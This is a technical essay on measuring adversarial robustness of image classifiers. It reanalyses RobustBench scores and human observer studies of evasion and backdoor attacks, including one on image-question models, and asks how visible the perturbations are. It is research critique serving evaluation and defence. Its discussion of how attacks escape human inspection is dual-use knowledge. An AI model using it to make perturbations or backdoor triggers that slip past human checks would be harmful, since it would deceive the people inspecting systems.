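To interpret a score, let Δ be the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and let I be the set that are invisible in the sense and under the viewing conditions that the claim specifies. The set I varies from image to image. For any set S, let R(S) be the share of test images that the model labels correctly no matter which perturbation from S an attacker adds. Enlarging S gives the attacker more options, so R(S) can only fall or stay the same.

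RobustBench is concerned with a model's accuracy under the worst perturbations in a permitted set. It uses AutoAttack to estimate this accuracy, and the resulting score is an upper bound on the true value. The score is not necessarily an upper bound on accuracy under the worst invisible perturbations, because the permitted set and the set of invisible perturbations only partly overlap.

RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 shows that the ℓ2 size of a change can be a poor guide to its visibility. The budget allows a change of 0.5 to one colour channel of a single pixel, which can leave a coloured dot on a plain background that many people would spot. It excludes brightening the whole image by three of 255 levels, a change with an ℓ2 size of about 0.65, although hardly anyone would notice this without the original for comparison.

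The ℓ∞ budget has the same problem. In tests by Sen and colleagues, observers began to notice an FGSM pattern on the panda photograph at about four steps, so at eight steps some of Δ is very likely visible. But moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by a hundred steps or more, and a viewer who sees only the shifted picture can't tell. A slightly warmer tint can add ten steps of red and go unnoticed. Researchers have been developing limits that fit human perception better, and Croce and colleagues list spatial shifts and colour changes among them.

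The invented model from earlier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and still gets 600 right under attack, so its score is 60%. If no invisible change of any kind can make it mislabel any of the 900, R(I) is 90%. If instead a one-pixel shift that nobody can see makes it mislabel 500 of the 900, R(I) is at most 40%. Both cases are compatible with a score of 60%, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on R(I).

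Even if the budget is large enough to cover every invisible change, the score A can exceed R(I). The set I then lies inside Δ, so R(I) is at least R(Δ). But A is also at least R(Δ), so either A or R(I) may be larger. In the invented example, AutoAttack might have missed invisible perturbations for 400 of the 600 images that seemed safe. If the 300 known failures still need visible changes, R(Δ) is 20% and R(I) is 50%, which is below the score of 60%.

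Such a large miss is unlikely for a conventional, heavily tested model, but corrections on the leaderboard show that misses happen. Only a proven lower bound would remove the doubt. If every invisible change fitted within 8/255, the 32.24% lower bound proved for the small network would also hold for invisible changes.

An AutoAttack run can give an upper bound on R(I), but only if observers judge whether the perturbations are visible. If people can't see the perturbation in an image that fools the model, the model has failed under an invisible change. R(I) can then be no higher than the model's ordinary accuracy minus the share of images with such a perturbation. If all the successful perturbations were invisible, this upper bound would equal A.

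Without observers, the only firm limit the leaderboard gives on a model's R(I) is its accuracy without an attack. R(I) cannot exceed that accuracy, because leaving an image alone is an invisible change. The CIFAR-10 leader mislabels 6.32% of unaltered images, so its R(I) cannot be above 93.68%.

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the accuracy of 186 RobustBench models on unaltered images with that of ordinarily trained models. Where a figure for exactly the same architecture was available, the robust models were on average 4.0 percentage points less accurate on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 board, 7.9 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so these comparisons are not controlled, but they suggest that training for robustness usually lowers the highest value that R(I) could take.

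A model with a high RobustBench score is very probably more accurate under invisible perturbations than an ordinarily trained one. An ordinarily trained model on the CIFAR-10 board has a robust accuracy of 0%, and since Szegedy and colleagues, researchers have fooled ordinary networks with changes of one or two steps in pixel value, which are as likely to be invisible as any. A model that resists most attacks at eight steps will resist most of those too. A high score is therefore some evidence of protection against invisible norm-bounded changes, but it doesn't measure how much protection the model has.

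### Attacks that use the whole budget

A model's failure on the leaderboard is also hard to interpret, because AutoAttack mostly doesn't minimise the perturbation. Its two versions of PGD raise the model's error as much as they can within the budget, and larger changes generally raise it more. In the sample run by Croce and colleagues, the largest change was 0.03137, the full 8/255. FAB does minimise the perturbation, but AutoAttack runs it only on images where both versions of PGD have failed. For most images on which an attack succeeds, we therefore know that some perturbation of up to 8/255 works, but not whether 1/255 would have been enough.

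Robust accuracy at a single budget can rank models in the wrong order for invisible perturbations. Suppose one model withstands every perturbation of up to 6/255 on every image but always fails at 7/255. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%. A second model fails at 1/255 on 40% of the images and withstands every perturbation of up to 8/255 on the rest, so it scores 60%. If people start to notice changes at 4/255, the first model is the better defence against invisible norm-bounded attacks, although it ranks last. Real models are unlikely to differ this starkly, but a score at one budget can't rule out such a reversal. An evaluator would have to run the attacks at several budgets, or search for the smallest successful perturbation of every image.

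The same problem affects observer studies that use the saved images. If people can't see the perturbations, invisible attacks on that model work. But visible perturbations don't show that the model is safe from invisible attacks, because a fainter version of the same pattern might also have fooled it.

### Whether attacks at 8/255 keep the label

The stated reason for the budgets is that the true label should stay the same, which is easier to test than invisibility. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the label stayed the same after fitting curves to predict how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount and quality of training data, and computing power. The curves flattened out near 90%, so either the curves were wrong or nobody could correctly classify about a tenth of the attacked images.

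The team took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members sorted each attacked image into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, at home or in their offices. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

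On average, the three people gave about 64% of the attacked images their original label, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to where the curves flattened.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the model. The others showed no clear object of the right class. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

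These percentages are rough. All three people belonged to the research team and knew the dataset, and they saw each attacked image before its unaltered version, so they had a second look at the subject. The model gets about 630 test images wrong even without an attack, so some of the 2,629 may have been hard to recognize from the start. Like an AutoAttack score, the human average might also be lower under a different attack, because these perturbations were designed to fool the model, not people.

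The share may also depend on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations fooled people more easily if they came from attacks on a robust network, so people may still see the original class more often when the attack targets an ordinary network. But the main finding, that some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, seems secure. It is consistent with Fort's example, in which the audience mistook a house for a road.

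The study doesn't measure visibility. The raters already knew the images had been altered, and they were asked only to name the object, not to say whether the image looked altered. An image covered in obvious grain counts as valid if the horse in it still looks like a horse, so any number of the 1,902 valid images, from none to all, could be visibly altered. The labels are evidence of visibility only when they change. If people see a horse in the original and a dog in the altered version, they can tell the two apart, and claim (a) is false for that pair. It's a little odd, then, that the paper's abstract describes the problem as making classifiers "robust to imperceptible perturbations".

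A RobustBench score of 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would still be marked wrong wherever an attack had made a horse look like a dog, because the benchmark keeps the original label, "horse".

### Changes outside the budget

Even if the budget misses many invisible changes, training against small perturbations might make a model's classifications more like people's in general. Changes that people can't see would then tend not to affect its classifications, whether or not they fall within the budget. Several studies offer some support for this, because images that researchers optimised to influence robust networks also influenced human viewers.

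A model that gains robustness within the perturbation budget can lose much of its robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest level of simulated fog. The ordinarily trained model labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. This result is only weak evidence about invisible changes, because fog that thick is plainly visible and adversarial training helps on average across all the types of corruption.

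Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust models with people more directly. They used a generative network to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently assign it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

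Four robust classifiers were used to make the pictures. Each agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at it, while a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other viewers about 86% of the time. The classifiers' figures are low partly because of the design: when two models disagree and a person has to side with one of them, the average agreement must be 50%. The result also shows that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

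Seventeen other RobustBench models give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also found no sign that models with higher accuracy under attack agreed with people more.

These pictures are not altered copies of photographs, so they contain no perturbation that could be visible or invisible. The study therefore can't show how robust models would respond to a one-pixel shift or a faint tint. But it weakens the general argument that a high score means human-like judgement and therefore resistance to other invisible changes. As Reznik and colleagues point out, training for norm-bounded robustness directly constrains a model's answers only on images very close to natural ones.

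### What the scores are for

Croce and colleagues would accept much of this. They call robustness to small ℓp perturbations "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in real use. They are clearly right that this robustness isn't sufficient, but it is necessary only when the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Once the horse has become a dog, a classifier should change its answer. Such label changes are hardly ever a concern at one step, but the 727 invalid images suggest that they sometimes are at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

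"RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark" also names uses for norm-bounded robustness that don't depend on what people can see. For instance, robust models can be better starting points for training on new tasks and can be easier to interpret. For these uses, the perturbation budget only has to be the same for every model, and 8/255 works well. The leaderboard has also been good at its main task of exposing defences that only seemed to work, such as the model with the published robust accuracy of 52.4%.

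Gilmer and colleagues question whether invisibility matters, arguing that real attackers, such as the pirate streaming a boxing match, seldom need it. If they are right, it matters little for security that RobustBench doesn't measure R(I).

But the same argument counts against using the scores to measure security, since an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has no reason to stay within 8/255 either. Some attackers do have to get past a person looking for signs of tampering. Defending against them requires knowing what that person can see, and a leaderboard run entirely by software cannot provide that information.

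## Reading detection rates: a study of 20 attacks

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Kansas and two partner universities, showed students images altered by 20 published attacks and counted how often the students flagged these images. They also report how often the students flagged unaltered images, so a reader can calculate d′.

### The design

Ten of the attacks were evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a finished model. The other ten were backdoor attacks, which tamper with a model during development. The model later gives a wrong label of the attacker's choice to any image that contains a "trigger", such as a small square in one corner. Some attacks came in several versions, making 23 settings in all. For evasion attacks that need a perturbation budget, the default budget was 8 out of 255. The team ran every attack on six datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of German traffic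 signs and three collections of digits.

Each questionnaire had 20 items and took one of three forms:

- **Side by side.** Students saw an original image and then a version altered by a randomly chosen attack, and said whether the two looked identical. In 10% of the pairs, they were identical.
- **With clean examples.** Students first saw three unaltered images from a dataset. They then judged 20 other images from the same dataset, one at a time, as benign or suspicious.
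- **No reference.** Students judged single images in the same way, but without the clean examples.

The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, some of whom already knew about adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues chose them because they resemble the system administrators who might have to inspect such images. Over six weeks, the team collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 annotations, split almost evenly between the three forms. Each response is a completed questionnaire, so fewer than 1,526 students may have taken part.

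| Share flagged | Side by side | With clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, all attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Most visible attack (square patch) | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| WaNet, which warps the image slightly | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Unaltered images | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

### What the averages contain

The side-by-side average of 75.9% depends heavily on which attacks the study included. Students flagged 17 of the attacks more than 70% of the time, and 11 of them more than 85% of the time. Adding five more patch attacks would raise the average without changing how visible any single attack is.

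The noise-based evasion attacks, which include FGSM and PGD, are the relevant group for a claim about small perturbations. Students flagged these 62.0% of the time side by side and 49.4% of the time with clean examples. Six of the nine attacks in this group keep to the budget of 8, but the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the model. Its root-mean-square change was about 1.9 steps, compared with 7.7 for FGSM, and students flagged it 23.3% of the time side by side. If the 62.0% weights the nine attacks equally, the other eight average about 67%.

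Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 spread over the whole image seems too large to go unnoticed. They have strong evidence against claim (a), that people can't tell the altered image from its original. The students called identical pairs different only about one time in twenty, so careless answers can't explain detection rates in the sixties. The students also worked quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or under five seconds a pair. An inspector who took longer would probably notice more.

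Their statement that the noise is noticeable to more than half of users doesn't follow, though, because the detection rate is a share of answers, not of people. A rate of 50% could mean that half the students always noticed the noise, or that every student noticed it on half of the images. The paper's averages can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a defender because, in the first case, an organisation could find the people who notice the noise and assign them to look for it.

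### Correcting for false alarms

When the students lost the clean examples, they flagged more altered images, 67.9% instead of 62.2%. Their false alarm rate also nearly doubled. The sensitivity index d′ takes both changes into account:

- With clean examples: d′ = z(62.2%) − z(12.46%) = 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46
- No reference: d′ = z(67.9%) − z(23.70%) = 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18

So the students without a reference flagged more images but were worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones. If the students with clean examples had been equally ready to answer "suspicious", with a false alarm rate of 23.70%, their d′ of 1.46 implies that they would have flagged about 77% of the altered images.

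WaNet's raw detection rate is a misleading measure of how visible its warping is. The rate rose from 17.8% with clean examples to 32.6% without them, almost entirely because students without examples were more willing to call any image suspicious. d′ was 0.23 with the examples and 0.27 without them, so the students could barely pick out the warped images in either condition.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate doesn't solve the problem. For WaNet, the difference is 5 percentage points with clean examples and 9 without, which again suggests a real improvement. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists this subtraction among the measures that still mix sensitivity with the observer's general tendency to say yes.

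Students flagged images with Instagram's Nashville filter only 33 to 39% of the time in these two conditions. Whichever condition had the higher rate, d′ lies between 0.71 and 0.87 with clean examples and between 0.28 and 0.44 without them. Seeing three clean pictures therefore seems to have helped students recognise the tint as unusual for the dataset. Without them, the filtered images were hard to tell from ordinary ones.

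### Do inexperienced inspectors miss more?

The detection rate rose when inspectors had no reference, though Liu and colleagues had expected it to fall. They therefore rejected other researchers' suggestion that adversarial examples are likely to get past "novice defenders" who don't know the dataset.

The study is right in the narrowest sense, because students missed 37.8% of altered images with clean examples and 32.1% without them. It also acknowledges that, without clean examples, the students flagged images more readily and wrongly flagged more unaltered ones. A lower miss rate alone doesn't show greater skill, since an inspector who flagged every image would miss none.

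The effect of the extra false alarms is easiest to see in an audit where few images are altered. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images are altered. At the rates with clean examples for reference, an inspector would flag about 6 of the altered images and 123 clean ones. At the rates without a reference, the inspector would flag about 7 altered images and 235 clean ones. The inspector would have to check over a hundred more clean images to find one more altered image.

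The fall in d′ suggests that unfamiliarity makes inspectors worse, which is closer to the view that Liu and colleagues rejected. A fall of 0.28 is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives the share of unaltered images, 10%, only for the side-by-side questionnaire. If the share was the same in the other two, and we treat all answers as independent, the fall is about four standard errors.

A more serious doubt is that d′ may partly reflect response bias. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is free of response bias only if the observer's impressions of altered and unaltered images both follow normal curves with the same spread. The altered images range from faint warps to blatant patches, so impressions of them almost certainly have a wider spread. In that case d′ changes when people become readier to say "suspicious", even if they see as well as before. To account for the whole fall,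 the spread for altered images would have to be nearly three times that for unaltered ones. That seems too much, but a smaller difference could account for part of the fall.

Looking at each kind of attack separately reduces this problem. The Nashville filter became clearly harder to identify without clean examples. Noise-based evasion attacks had a detection rate of between about 54% and 61% without a reference, so their d′ fell from 1.14 to between 0.8 and 1.0. Detection of WaNet hardly changed. Overall, losing the clean examples probably made the students somewhat worse at spotting many of the attacks, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

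The study did not compare experienced inspectors with inexperienced ones. All three groups were computer science students, and the two single-image conditions differed only in whether participants saw three clean pictures first. Three pictures give little familiarity with a dataset, and someone who had worked with it for months might do much better than either single-image group.

### Differences between datasets

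The overall false alarm rates combine datasets with very different rates. On ImageNet, students flagged fewer than 5.5% of the unaltered images in every condition. On MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits over patches of photographs, they flagged 30.3% when they had clean examples for reference and 48.8% when they had no reference. MNIST-M images look odd even when unaltered. Liu and colleagues point out that many tiny benchmark images contain blurs and unnatural edges, so people can reasonably call an unaltered image "suspicious".

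Without a reference, a detection rate of 50% would therefore give a d′ of at least 1.60 on ImageNet, where students rarely flagged clean images, but only 0.03 on MNIST-M, which means almost no ability to tell altered images from clean ones. Using the overall false alarm rate of 23.70% for both datasets would give 0.72, which is too low for ImageNet and too high for MNIST-M. A study that reports detection rates by dataset should also report false alarm rates by dataset.

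The detection rates also varied with the images. Noise was harder to notice in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, and small patches were harder to notice in larger pictures. Students often flagged most attacks on synthetic digits with plain backgrounds. The team also computed 24 image-distance and image-quality scores, but these followed much the same pattern on all six datasets and didn't show these differences. Liu and colleagues name Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet as an example of a quite stealthy attack.

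Some of the variation may come from the display. The questionnaires showed the small images at four times their original size, with white padding around them, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 200 by 200 pixels. Enlarging a picture makes its pixel noise coarser and easier to see, while shrinking one tends to blur the noise away, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of ImageNet's advantage comes from its detailed content. The CIFAR-10 results also apply to enlarged images, and people viewing the same files at their original size might miss far more of the perturbations.

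### What pooling does to d′

The d′ values above come from pooled rates, meaning that they combine everyone's answers before applying the formula. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only observers who are similar in both sensitivity and response bias. An invented pair of observers shows why. Both have a d′ of 2, but one is cautious and the other is quick to accuse:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
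|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious observer | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| Quick observer | 97.7% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Both pooled | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 |

Neither observer has a d′ close to 1.28. Pooling responses from people who differ only in caution makes them look less perceptive than they are, so the attack looks stealthier.

This matters when comparing students with and without clean examples. Three clean pictures give everyone a similar idea of what is normal, whereas students without them have to set their own standard. If those standards varied more, the pooled d′ would fall even if each student could detect the attacks just as well. False alarm rates also vary more between datasets when there is no reference, from under 5.5% to 48.8%, which would have a similar effect.

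Calculating d′ for each observer and then averaging would solve this, but a 20-item questionnaire gives too few answers per observer. If 10% of the images are unaltered, each student sees about two of them, so the only possible false alarm rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. A statistical model that estimates sensitivity and bias for all observers together could make better use of such data, provided the researchers release the individual answers.

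### Carlini-Wagner beside the original

The Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest detection rate of any attack side by side, and 23.3% sounds like good evidence that people can't see it. Yet the students called identical pairs different only 5.23% of the time, so they were more than four times as likely to say "different" when the attack had altered the image. The simple formula gives

d′ = z(23.3%) − z(5.23%) = −0.73 + 1.62 = 0.89

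If the team divided the altered pairs evenly among the 23 settings, about 390 answers probably concerned this attack. About 1,000 concerned identical pairs. Sampling error alone then gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. The true range is wider because each student gave many answers and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but zero is still well outside it. Some students could see some of these perturbations, although most of the perturbations went unreported.

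The 0.89 measures how well the answers separated altered pairs from identical pairs. It isn't comparable with the 1.46 and 1.18 for single images, because a viewer comparing two images perceives both with some error and has to decide whether the apparent difference is larger than those errors would produce. A given rate of correct answers therefore implies a larger underlying difference between the images than the simple formula gives.

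Pallier (2003), in *R/dprime.R*, a file of functions for the statistics language R, implements formulas for this task. One of them is

d′ = 2z(½[1 + √(2p − 1)]), where p = Φ(½[z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)])

This assumes that the viewer judges each image separately and then compares the two verdicts. For Carlini-Wagner, p is 0.673 and d′ is 1.64. Another formula in the file assumes that the viewer responds only to the size of the difference between the images, and gives a d′ of 1.71. Neither formula fits the questionnaire exactly. For example, both allow either kind of image to come first, but the students always saw the original first.

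The choice of formula thus nearly doubles d′, and we can't tell from the pooled rates which strategy the students used. But the perturbations count as visible under either formula. For the same students in a two-way forced choice, a d′ of 0.89 would correspond to 74% correct answers and a d′ of 1.71 to 89%, both far above the sample claim's 56% limit for "invisible".

A forced choice would also have removed the need to correct for false alarms. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants viewed groups of five images and had to pick the one that contained a backdoor trigger. Guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, and the paper reports error rates statistically indistinguishable from that.

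### The failed run on Mechanical Turk

Liu and colleagues had first planned to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tried the side-by-side questionnaire there, paying $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires and accepting only workers with approval rates above 95%. As a check, every questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of totally different ones.

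The workers answered "different" about half the time for both kinds of pair, so their d′ was close to zero even for obvious differences. The approval rates hadn't screened out the careless workers. The team concluded that the answers were almost completely random and linked this to other reports of declining data quality on the site.

Without the check pairs, the team might have misread the workers' detection rate of about 50% as a sign that the attacks were moderately stealthy. The students had almost the same detection rate, 49.4%, for noise-based evasion attacks with clean examples, but their false alarm rate was 12.46%, compared with about 50% for the workers.

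Pairs with obvious differences are as important a check as identical pairs. A participant who answers "identical" every time without looking will have a false alarm rate of zero, and only an unmistakable difference will expose them. In the student study, the square patch can serve as this check, and students missed it in only 1.1% of their side-by-side answers. If a student who clicks at random says "different" half the time, no more than about 2% of the answers can have been random clicks, so random clicking explains very few of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations that went unreported.

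## Checking the small observer studies in attack and defence papers

Liu and colleagues tested attacks that other researchers had designed. More often, an attack's designers run the only observer study of it and report it in a few paragraphs or a supplement. Many of these studies are informative, but the headline percentage may support only a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper. A good way to check such a study is to list every kind of image the observers saw and every answer they could give, then work out what a person who noticed nothing would have scored.

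### False alarm rates left out of the conclusion

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an observer study for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which presents an attack on AI models that answer questions about images. Participants looked at 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". On average across ten groups of users, participants identified 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images at 16/255 pass a human check, even when people know to look for perturbations.

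The table with these figures also gives the share of originals that participants correctly called clean, which was 98% in the test at 16/255 and 93.1% in the test at 8/255. The false alarm rates were therefore 2% and 6.9%:

- At 16/255: d′ = z(42%) − z(2%) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85
- At 8/255: d′ = z(27.4%) − z(6.9%) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

In a two-way forced choice, these values would correspond to about 90% correct answers at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255, so the perturbations were visible at both budgets. The participants were cautious about flagging images. At 16/255, about 21 of every 22 images they flagged were altered. If they had been willing to flag 20% of the clean images, then with the same ability to tell clean from altered, they would have flagged about 84% of the altered images at 16/255 and 52% at 8/255.

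The d′ of 1.85 is approximate, because a false alarm rate of 2% means half an image out of 25. A rate of 1% would give a d′ of 2.1 and 4% would give 1.5, but either would still mean a visible change. Zhao and colleagues did not test observers at 4/255, where the perturbations should be harder to see. At that budget, the attack succeeded on three GPT-6 models only 13 to 20% of the time, compared with 58 to 68% at 16/255.

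In a second study, ten participants saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, but all 40 were, ten by each of four attacks at 16/255. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from an earlier and a newer version of the team's own method. These rates had to average 50% because everyone picked 20 of the 40 images. The rates therefore rank the attacks by visibility but can't show how visible any of them is. If Zhao and colleagues had replaced the most visible attack with a fainter one, the rates for the others would have risen without any change to their images.

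#### Bird photographs at four budgets

The study in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, by Redgrave and Czajka, is much larger, with 330 participants. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, shown unaltered and at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The examples they saw beforehand included one at 1/255, to show how hard the task could be. They flagged most of the images at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations.

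A reviewer should first read the false alarm rate off the paper's chart of detection rates, where it is the value at a budget of zero. The written results also imply a rough upper limit. Participants should flag clean images as altered no more often than images at 1/255, which they almost always missed. If they flagged at most 20% of the 1/255 images, the false alarm rate was probably no higher than 20%. In that case, d′ was at least 0.84 at 4/255 and 1.68 at 8/255. This is strong evidence that forewarned viewers can see many perturbations of 8/255 in photographs of this size.

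The evidence that people can't see changes of 1/255 or 2/255 is weaker, because 40 of the 50 images were altered and participants may have expected fewer. Suppose a participant could see every perturbation but assumed that half the images were clean. If they sorted the images into two equal groups, they would put all 20 images at 4/255 and 8/255 in the altered group, along with five of the ten at 2/255, and call every image at 1/255 clean. Real participants judged the images one at a time and can't have sorted them so neatly, but expecting more clean images could still have lowered the detection rates for the faintest changes.

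Participants also saw every version of each picture. Once they had seen a bird, they could compare later versions with their memory of it, so the study tests something between claim (a), with a reference image, and claim (b), without one. The comparison probably helped them spot the larger perturbations. It may also have made the faintest ones seem clean next to the version at 8/255.

Redgrave and Czajka suggest that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most model failures at 8/255. But their participants had seen examples and had nothing to do except look for perturbations. An operator with other work to do would probably notice fewer.

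### What someone who sees nothing would score

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, by Xu and colleagues, describes perturbations to face photographs that are meant to stop image generators from learning to imitate the people in them. In its observer study, 26 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of photographs at each of three perturbation budgets, which gave 780 answers per budget. One photograph in every pair was perturbed, but the volunteers could answer that the two were the same.

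Observers were right 35% of the time at a perturbation size of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues call the 35% "statistically identical to random chance for this 3-choice task" and conclude that people can't distinguish the images at 4/255.

A person who sees no difference has no reason to press the three buttons equally often, which is what a chance score of one in three assumes. If they answer "the same" for a share q of the pairs, their expected score is (1 − q)/2, which can be anything from 0% to 50%. A score of 35% fits pure guessing only if q is 30%, meaning that people who saw no difference still picked a side 70% of the time.

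If volunteers instead answered "the same" whenever they saw no difference, the 35% is the share of perturbations they saw. The true share depends on how often they guessed:

| Budget | Correct answers | Share seen if they always guessed a side when unsure | Share seen if they always answered "the same" when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 22% | 61% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 77% | 88% |

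Guessing alone can't be expected to give more than 50%, so the results at 8/255 and 16/255 are evidence of visible changes regardless of how the volunteers guessed. At 4/255, the volunteers may have seen none of the perturbations or about a third of them.

A breakdown of the wrong answers would help settle this. At 4/255, the volunteers correctly picked the perturbed photograph 273 times. If they couldn't see any difference, they should have picked the original by mistake about as often. Fewer than about 230 such mistakes would suggest they saw some of the perturbations, even if "the same" was their most common answer.

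Xu and colleagues also convert the scores to a scale of visibility using Thurstone's 1927 model, and get −0.39 at 4/255, 0.28 at 8/255 and 1.23 at 16/255. They take the negative value as confirmation that the images were indistinguishable. But the model is for choices between two items, where people who see no difference are right 50% of the time, which gives a value of zero. A negative value would mean that people tended to mistake the original for the perturbed image. The value is negative here only because Xu and colleagues counted "the same" as a wrong answer.

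#### When both images "look clean"

The answer options cause a similar problem in the study in *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), which presents an attack that changes only a patch of the image, covering 14% of it and supposed to blend in. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of one clean and one altered image, ten with the new patch and ten with a patch made by PGD at 16/255. They could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean or that both looked adversarial. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch and 94.5% of those with the PGD patch.

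The new patch is much less conspicuous than the PGD patch, since the same people judged both in the same way. But the 4.2% doesn't show that it is invisible. People could answer "both look clean" because they saw no difference, or because they saw one but thought neither picture looked tampered with. Someone who noticed that part of a wall was darker in one picture might well have chosen this answer. The result is better evidence for claim (c), that people don't suspect tampering, than for claim (a), that they can't tell the images apart.

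The comparison with PGD may also have encouraged this answer. Half the pairs contained a patch that nearly everyone spotted, so participants had a clear idea of what an adversarial image looked like. An image with a subtler change might have seemed clean by comparison.

The 4.2% of answers that were correct is about 12 of 280, and its significance depends on how often participants picked the wrong image. If they also did that about 12 times, they were probably guessing. If they did it only twice, luck would be hard to credit for the 12 correct answers, and some of the patches must have been visible.

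### Conclusions that go beyond the question

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) avoided most of these problems. Its 35 participants each judged 240 pairs of images as "identical" or "different". The images were identical in 80 pairs. In another 80, one image came from a standard iterative attack, and in the remaining 80, one came from a new version that concentrates its changes in the busy parts of a picture. Each pair appeared for five seconds. Participants rarely judged identical pairs to be "different".

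The new attack was much harder to see than the standard one, and participants called its pairs "identical" significantly more than half the time. But they gave that answer significantly less often than they did for pairs that really were identical, so they saw some of the perturbations. Göpfert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the new images "are not perceived as differing from their respective originals".

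Comparing the rate with 50% can't support that conclusion. People who see no difference in the altered pairs should call them "identical" about as often as they do the identical pairs, which here was nearly always. An attack that people spotted 45% of the time would also pass the 50% test. Suppose participants called 2% of identical pairs and 20% of altered pairs "different". The simple formula would then give a d′ of 1.2, even though participants called 80% of the altered pairs "identical".

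An older study, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), tested whether people could still recognise altered digits, not whether they could see the alterations. In it, 349 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said whether each image showed a handwritten digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. For altered digits, the figure was about 90% if the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% if it had changed more. The paper concludes that below the 14.29% threshold "humans cannot perceive the perturbation".

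Nobody asked the workers whether they could see a change. The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels in a digit, and the attack set each pixel it changed to full brightness. People can often read a 7 even when they can see white specks around it. The study is evidence for claim (d), that the label stays the same, although the workers identified the altered digits correctly slightly less often than the originals.

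In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed images one at a time to 130 Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether each looked "natural and realistic", which is closer to asking whether the perturbation is visible. They collected 1,953 answers. The workers said yes for 77.3% of the images from PGD at 16/255 and 80.7% of those from the paper's own attack, which disguises its changes as stains and other natural patterns. They said yes for only 19.0% of images with a conspicuous patch, so they were evidently paying attention.

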